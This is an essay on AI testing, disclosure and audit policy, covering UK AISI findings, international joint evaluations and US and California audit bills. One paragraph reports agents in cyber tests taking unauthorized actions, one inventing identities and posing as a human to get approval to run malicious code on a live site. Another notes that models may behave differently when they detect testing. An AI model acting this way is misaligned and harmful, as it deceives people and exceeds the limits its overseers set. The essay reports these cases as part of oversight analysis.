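The institute publishes research and testing software freely, but it often doesn't name the models it tests. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted two detailed evaluations of named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute published results for 22 other models without naming them. Testers made 1.8 million attempts to break those models' safeguards. They succeeded at least sometimes with every model and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts.

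A buyer can't use that average to choose among the 22. CAICT's anonymous results for Chinese models have the same defect, and a reader who faults CAICT for it should also fault UK AISI. UK AISI, like CAISI, has a practical reason for discretion because developers share their models voluntarily, but it does send its findings to the companies. According to CEPA, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release.

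None of these accounts explains who sees a draft before publication, or which ministers and companies can ask for changes. A published list of reviewers and the changes each requested would be better evidence of independence than the institute's reputation.

The institute has also released findings that developers can't have welcomed. On 4 August 2026 it reported 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its cyber tests. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval to run malicious code on a live website. The disclosure was awkward for the institute too, because its tests had reached real people and organizations.

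Narayan backed the disclosure in a statement to The Indian Express but described the behaviour more gently, saying that the institute had caught it and "stopped it quickly". The institute's own post described some of the activity as "sustained" and potentially harmful. Readers could compare the two descriptions only because the institute had published its own. The White House's request to withhold models came seven weeks later, and no source connects the two events.

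Results that embarrassed British ministers are harder to find. On 30 November 2026 the institute's directors published a warning about the growing risks, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was once doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months.

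The prime minister had asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and the letter supported his plan to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. The measurements may well be right, but a warning that helps a politician's campaign is weak evidence of whether he would have allowed the opposite finding. An unfavourable test result for an AI system that the British government uses would be stronger evidence. None of the findings described here is of that kind, just as none of the Chinese results described earlier embarrassed the Chinese state.

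### The network's joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the new name as a return to the science of measurement. Britain also became the network's coordinator. The American and British institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names.

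The network's members have run three joint exercises.

| Date | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages |
| Published February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
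| Published July 2025 | The same nine | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

In the first exercise, the three teams met weekly and wrote down every choice that might affect a score, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. One was "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Another was the limit on an answer's length. If one team cuts answers off after 200 words and another allows 1,000, the first will mark some correct solutions wrong because the model never reached the final answer. The teams also used two testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to see how well the programs could work together.

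*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) describes the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of AI graders varied by language. An institute that tests only in English, or trusts an AI grader in every language, could honestly report that a model is safe when it is unsafe for most of its users.

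In the third exercise, participants in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tried to agree on how to test agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, names Britain, Singapore and Japan as the leaders. The United States does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise, although it remains a member of the network. None of the published descriptions gives a reason. The second exercise was under way around the time the US administration changed, so politics may explain the absence, but so could a lack of staff or a different research plan.

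These exercises are good at catching differences in method, but they have not yet tested whether members would correct one another on a result that a government cares about. Llama's score in school mathematics, for example, has little political importance. A harder test would be for Japan and Canada to repeat CAISI's comparison of Chinese and American models, with an agreement to publish whatever they found.

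In July 2026 the network finished its first guide for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and keep logs. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a paper by Canada's institute that argues for as much openness as possible. The paper proposes "selective disclosure", which would withhold only sensitive material such as jailbreak methods or questions about chemical weapons. Unlike selective release, it depends on how dangerous the details are, not on whether a result is embarrassing.

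### Two international panels

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mostly assess existing research, so they can't reveal a test that every government has kept secret. But they can stop one government from presenting its own reading of the public evidence as settled.

Britain commissioned the safety report and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, along with the European Union and the UN. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent writers decide what goes in. The report describes many disagreements as open questions among experts, and readers usually can't tell which country's adviser wanted a passage changed.

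The UN panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. Governments therefore vote on the whole list, and a state can object publicly to the membership. It is less clear how the panel will record objections from its own members. Neither body requires governments to approve its text line by line, as they do for the summaries of the UN's climate panel. That approval gives political weight to a summary, but it also gives every government a chance to weaken a sentence.

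The two panels are not entirely separate. In January 2026 a British minister told Parliament that the UK had also helped shape the UN initiatives, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). If both panels reach the same conclusion, they may also have relied on the same published papers.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
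| Who controls the text | The chair and writers, after comments from advisers | The panel's members |
| United States in 2026 | Declined to back the February edition | Voted against the appointment of the members |
| China in 2026 | Backed the report | Voted for the appointments |

The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. In September, President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". American scientists can still take part in both efforts, and neither the US refusal nor China's support shows whether either panel's findings are right. China has long preferred to discuss AI at the UN, where it has many allies, and backing a panel commits it to very little.

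### What rivals could safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation on each of four kinds of technical work would make AI more powerful in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving that an audit's reported results are accurate | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat |
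| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country or company bends the standard to suit itself |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or computing power | A partner uses it to build stronger models, or plants a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for help with weapons | The tests reveal what a government knows about weapons |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification methods and shared protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Verification can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses, which would make a hidden flaw easier to find.

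The most serious objection to joint evaluations is that they could leak sensitive information. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains expert knowledge about which steps are difficult. Even without the answers, the questions could help a rival's weapons programme or show the rival what another government fears. A test of whether a model can help attack a power grid may require details of how the real grid works.

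The work that is safest to share may be the least informative. Chinese and American institutes could repeat the network's first exercise with little risk, because it used a downloadable model and public questions. Repeating it would show whether their methods produce matching results, but would reveal nothing about the most dangerous capabilities. They could make the exercise more useful by adding a Chinese open-weight model, so that each side had to publish results about a model from its own country.

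In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that the two countries should start before they trust each other. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitors, satellites and inspections instead of goodwill. AI developers could likewise let third parties run repeatable tests, keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and use cryptography to prove facts about a model without revealing its weights.

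Dong concedes that governments would still argue over where to set red lines and where test data should come from, and that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The essay is less specific about what China would open to inspection. Dong criticizes the selective access to Anthropic's Mythos but doesn't name a Chinese laboratory that would accept the proposed checks. An offer to let foreign testers examine an unreleased Chinese model would make the argument much more persuasive.

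CnAISDA, the network that speaks for China in talks with foreign institutes, is an obvious place to discuss such an offer. Singer and colleagues found that its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. They could probably take a proposal to senior officials. But CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, so a joint exercise would need one of its members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, and someone with authority to promise that the results would be published.

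### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Civil nuclear inspections are a counterexample to the argument that outside checks can't work in China because its regulators aren't independent of the Communist Party. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, which both sit within party-led ministries. The inspectors don't need these bodies to be independent, because they can count and measure nuclear material themselves.

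IAEA inspections in China are a narrow precedent. China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state, so it decides which civil sites to offer, and the IAEA chooses from that list. The United States has a similar arrangement, and military sites remain closed in both countries. Under an AI agreement on the same terms, inspectors could verify the models each government declared without seeing its most worrying projects.

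AI is also harder to keep track of than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal it in a container and check the seal later. But someone can copy a model's weights in minutes and change how the model behaves by giving it new instructions. Inspectors would have to verify the particular copy, its instructions and the test, then return whenever any of them changed.

Governments can also withdraw, as North Korea did from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested a nuclear weapon. Inspections were still useful before it left. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match the samples taken at its facilities. The agency couldn't force the country to explain the difference, but other governments knew that North Korea's declaration was unreliable.

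## Which rules for disclosure and outside audit are proposed, and would they hold?

In 2026 the White House, members of Congress and the state of California proposed rules for outside checks on AI developers. Most would make companies disclose more, but few would protect an evaluator whom an official wants to silence. Each proposal can be tested by asking what the public would still learn if a senior official ordered the evaluator to stop publishing, as officials reportedly did at CAISI in June.

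Many of the proposals depend on third-party audits, in which the auditor is neither the developer nor the government that relies on the result.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. An internal team checks those controls, and an external auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

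Two months later, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines. The companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, CNA (2026) reported, and "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so missing either date breaks no law. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had warned the Senate that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

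Under the accord, the developer chooses the auditor and can presumably replace it. The auditor reports to the board, and neither account mentions a public report, so a senior official would have no public report to block. If an auditor wanted to publish its findings anyway, the official could pressure the company, which controls the auditor's access. The White House used that kind of influence in September, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

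A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. To judge whether the audit is worth much, readers would need to know who the auditor is, what it may examine and whether it may publish without permission.

### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. For evaluators, the bills differ mainly in who does the testing.

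The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The bill's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released the draft text on 2 December.

These evaluators would be more exposed to pressure from officials than a private auditor would. If the Commerce Secretary told them to stop publishing, they could keep testing, and companies would still have to make the disclosures described in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), such as incident reports. But the public could no longer check those disclosures against the government's findings. The Secretary could also block a disfavoured company's model,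 or approve a favoured company's, and withhold the test results that would show whether the decision was sound. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to publish the evaluators' findings, but their news article is short and could easily have left one out.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might lead to the disclosure of some results anyway. A company attacked by an AI agent could sue and demand the developer's test records, and an official would find a court case harder to stop than a government report. But this would help only after someone had been harmed.

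Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Private bodies called independent verification organizations would do the testing. Officials couldn't dismiss these organizations' staff, but a developer waiting for approval would have a strong reason not to annoy the department that grants it, and might press its verifier to keep quiet.

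The FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision adds audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

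The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) proposes two outside checks. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether that framework is adequate. The second check is much more useful, because a company can pass the first by following a weak framework.

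Developers pay for the annual audit, but developers and verifiers may not have a financial interest in each other. The Commerce Secretary appoints an under secretary, who licenses the verifiers and can revoke their licences. The licensing rules must ensure that verifiers are independent of the AI industry, but the bill's list of required rules doesn't include independence from the Commerce Department.

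An official who wanted to suppress a report could therefore threaten the verifier's licence. The licence can be revoked if new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete, and an official could argue that about almost any AI test. Even if the verifier won in court, it might lose its clients while waiting for the ruling.

State attorneys general offer some protection against this. Under the July bill, they may opt in to receive reports and can enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). They don't answer to the Commerce Secretary, so an order to stop publishing wouldn't bind them. But the under secretary may write the procedures for sending them the reports. If every report had to pass through the department first, an official could still hold it back.

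### Putting CAISI into law

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have made CAISI a permanent body with its own statute. It authorized $100 million a year for 2027–2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That is almost seven times CAISI's current appropriation, which her office puts at $15 million a year.

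The draft would have done little for CAISI's independence. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed the director. CAISI's listed duties included evaluating AI systems and licensing private verifiers, but not publishing its evaluations. A secretary could have ordered the same halt as in June 2026, and the extra money would have paid for more tests that the public couldn't see. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors later split the draft into 11 smaller bills and moved the frontier safety rules into the FRONTIER Act.

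The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger CAISI, called "CAISI+", which would stay in the Commerce Department. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and would have the right to call emergency meetings.

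That would give the centre more influence and probably make bad news harder for the president to ignore. But the plan has no fixed term for the director, no protection against dismissal and no duty to publish test results. If an official halted publication, the remaining checks would be an annual report to Congress and a review after three years by the GAO, Congress's auditor. Members of Congress might learn of a suppressed result, but probably too late to affect a model's release.

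### State laws

California's new law SB 813 creates a framework for independent verifiers. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A registry helps readers see who is qualified, but it doesn't by itself make an auditor's findings public. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would make independent testing mandatory during training, development and deployment.

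The Commerce Secretary can't give orders to a California agency or an auditor on the state's register. Federal officials could still classify some results or pressure the developer. A governor may also not want to upset companies that pay a lot of tax in the state. But California elects its attorney general separately, so the governor can't dismiss that official for pursuing a case.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that the Great American AI Act would have "federalized". Federalizing them would have put more of the oversight under one federal department. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override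 state laws. The newer federal bills set a minimum and let states go further, so state regulators would still be at work if federal oversight stopped.

| Arrangement | Who tests or audits | Who has power over the tester | What an order to stop publishing would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor | The developer | Little, since no public report is promised |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | The Commerce Department | Probably silence the evaluators; companies' own disclosures continue |
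| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The developer, and indirectly the department that approves its models | Not bind a verifier directly, but pressure through the developer might work |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | The developer and the under secretary | Put a verifier's licence at risk; state attorneys general might keep copies |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI and private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary | Silence CAISI |
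| CAISI+ proposal | Government testers | The Commerce Department and the White House | Silence the testers; Congress might find out later |
| California's two laws | Private verifiers and auditors | The developer, under state standards | Have no direct force if it came from a federal official |

### Pressure from officials and pressure from clients

Moving tests out of government would protect them from pressure by ministers but expose them to pressure from the companies. An auditor hired by a developer will want to be hired again. It also needs access to the developer's models, logs and staff, which the developer can make more difficult. METR acknowledged a version of this problem in its Hugging Face investigation.

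A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how badly outside audits can fail. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. So of every 93 plants that passed, at least 52 (56%) should have failed.

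The researchers then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a dirty plant as clean, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. AI audits also require more judgement than measuring a chimney's emissions and would be harder for outsiders to recheck. But the Gujarat auditors reported what their clients wanted even with a standard test and a numerical limit, so an AI auditor with vaguer standards would have more room to do the same.

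The bills deal with only part of this problem. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a developer could still hire a friendlier evaluator the next year. Evaluators can usually work out which report will win the next contract without being told.

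Anthropic's draft has better access rules than the July FRONTIER Act and would employ auditors on a continuing basis, as Charlie Bullock noted in comments included in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also thought the access rules might conflict with the constitutional limits on searches. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed evaluators with "employee-like access" inside every leading company. They would see far more than METR did in its six days at OpenAI, but the law would still need to specify who can remove them.

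### Which features would survive a stop order?

Publication deadlines and copies held elsewhere mainly protect against interference by officials, while random assignment and independent funding mainly protect against interference by developers. None of these measures is enough alone.

A fixed term with removal only for cause would have made it harder to dismiss Collin Burns as CAISI's director. A fixed term alone gives little protection. The US Commissioner of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but in August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer about a year and a half into hers, hours after her bureau published poor employment figures.

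A clause that allows dismissal only for misconduct may not hold either. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent boards that had such clauses while the members' lawsuits continued. The head of the GAO has better protection because the GAO belongs to Congress. The term is 15 years, and only Congress can end it early. The head of an AI testing office in the legislative branch could have the same protection, but the office might have more trouble getting agencies and companies to cooperate.

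*A duty to publish by a deadline.* After McEntarfer's dismissal, her bureau published the next month's employment figures on the scheduled day. A missing report would have been obvious to everyone who used the figures. CAISI has no fixed schedule that would expose a missing report.

A disclosure deadline needs somebody to enforce it. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The researchers thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

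Publication of test results could instead be the default. A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Congress could apply the same idea to test results by requiring publication within 30 days unless a named official objects in writing, so that any decision to withhold them leaves a record. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July 2026, so under this rule it would have published by 7 August unless an official had objected.

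A public summary with a classified annex would let a testing body report that a model can help with a serious attack without explaining how. But officials can move too much into the annex, as the Pentagon's weapons testing office once did. A law could prevent some of this by specifying what the summary must contain. At a minimum, readers need the model, the date, the subjects tested, whether the model crossed a danger threshold, and how many findings are in the annex. The July FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem by requiring justifications for redactions, but it allows them on broad grounds, including trade secrets and public safety.

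*A right for testers to publish dissent.* Members of the US National Transportation Safety Board can attach dissenting statements to an accident report. Giving AI testers the same right would help if an official softened a finding, because a tester could object in public. It would not help if an official ordered the whole report withheld, unless testers could also publish their dissent separately. Few testers would use the right without protection from dismissal.

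Assigning auditors at random would prevent AI developers from choosing lenient ones. If five firms are qualified to audit a developer and one is lenient, a developer with a free choice can hire that firm every year. With random assignment, it has a one in five chance of getting that firm each year, and a 0.8% chance of getting it three years in a row (0.2^3 = 0.008). Another memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would help assign auditors neutrally.

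The disadvantage of changing auditors is that each new one has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, which takes considerable work when transcripts run to millions of tokens. Assigning each auditor for a single, non-renewable three-year term would be a reasonable compromise.

A fee on all large developers would pay auditors without letting any one company decide who gets the money. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a federal AI authority funded by charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The cost would be small for the largest companies. If six developers that only just met the "very large" spending threshold split CAISI+'s highest estimated annual cost of $155 million, each would pay about $26 million, or about 0.8% of its average yearly AI spending.

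A levy also frees a testing body from annual budget fights, but it doesn't prevent political interference. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects companies' auditors, gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, still removed its chairman in 2021.

One proposed rule would require the testing body to send every complete report to an outside institution on the day the report was finished, before anyone decided whether to publish it. An official could still stop publication but wouldn't control the only copy, and later edits would be easy to find. Congress's intelligence committees could hold classified reports, and state attorneys general could hold the others.

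The second body also needs the power to release what it holds. The GAO lacked that power when the Pentagon blocked its F-35 report. A better rule would let that body publish a minimum summary itself after a fixed period, and an independent judge would settle any dispute about secrets.

A deadline and a deposit rule would have made the reported June halt much harder to sustain. CAISI's staff could still have obeyed the instruction, but Congress would have known which reports existed, and officials would have had to explain each one they withheld. Neither rule would stop officials from ordering CAISI not to run a test. Preventing that would require a duty to test certain models or a second tester outside the officials' control.

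### Objections

Some test results are dangerous to publish, but none of the features above requires a testing body to release the dangerous details, and most of the public value is in the summary. Sometimes even a summary can be risky. For example, stating that an unreleased model can break into bank systems might encourage thieves to steal its weights. A short delay while the developer improves its security would be justified, but the testing body should set an end date for the delay.

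Delay is also a problem with the bills. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not start until July 2028. The White House accord promises auditors by the end of December 2026. For the next year or two, the main outside checks on American developers will probably be voluntary, so the terms of the first contracts for those checks will matter a great deal.

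Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece, warns that a handful of licensed firms could become a bottleneck for the industry. The July FRONTIER Act would limit this risk by requiring licensed verifiers only for the largest developers, and the GAO would report every year on whether there were enough assessors. Some auditors could also get clearances. But a shortage of auditors would make random assignment less useful, since a pool of two firms offers little protection if one is lenient.

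Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition should bring in more firms and better methods, but if developers choose their verifiers, firms may compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat seem to have done. The July bill partly addresses this, because a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous. This doesn't apply if the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so verifiers have a good reason to put their concerns in writing.

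Auditors may not have many methods to use yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework relies on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist". A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that because the tests are still to be invented, the government should license private verifiers instead of only funding CAISI. Private firms may well invent the tests faster, but weak methods are also a reason to publish more about each test, since outsiders can't improve a method they haven't seen.

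The government could use stronger powers for political ends. Bullock suggested that someone who cares about safety might still weaken the FRONTIER Act's emergency shutdown power if they didn't trust the executive branch. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. Anthropic would benefit from that rule, since the government forced it to suspend its best models in June. The rule is still a sensible protection, and it would also help with disclosure, because court cases are normally public and the department would have to show a judge its evidence.
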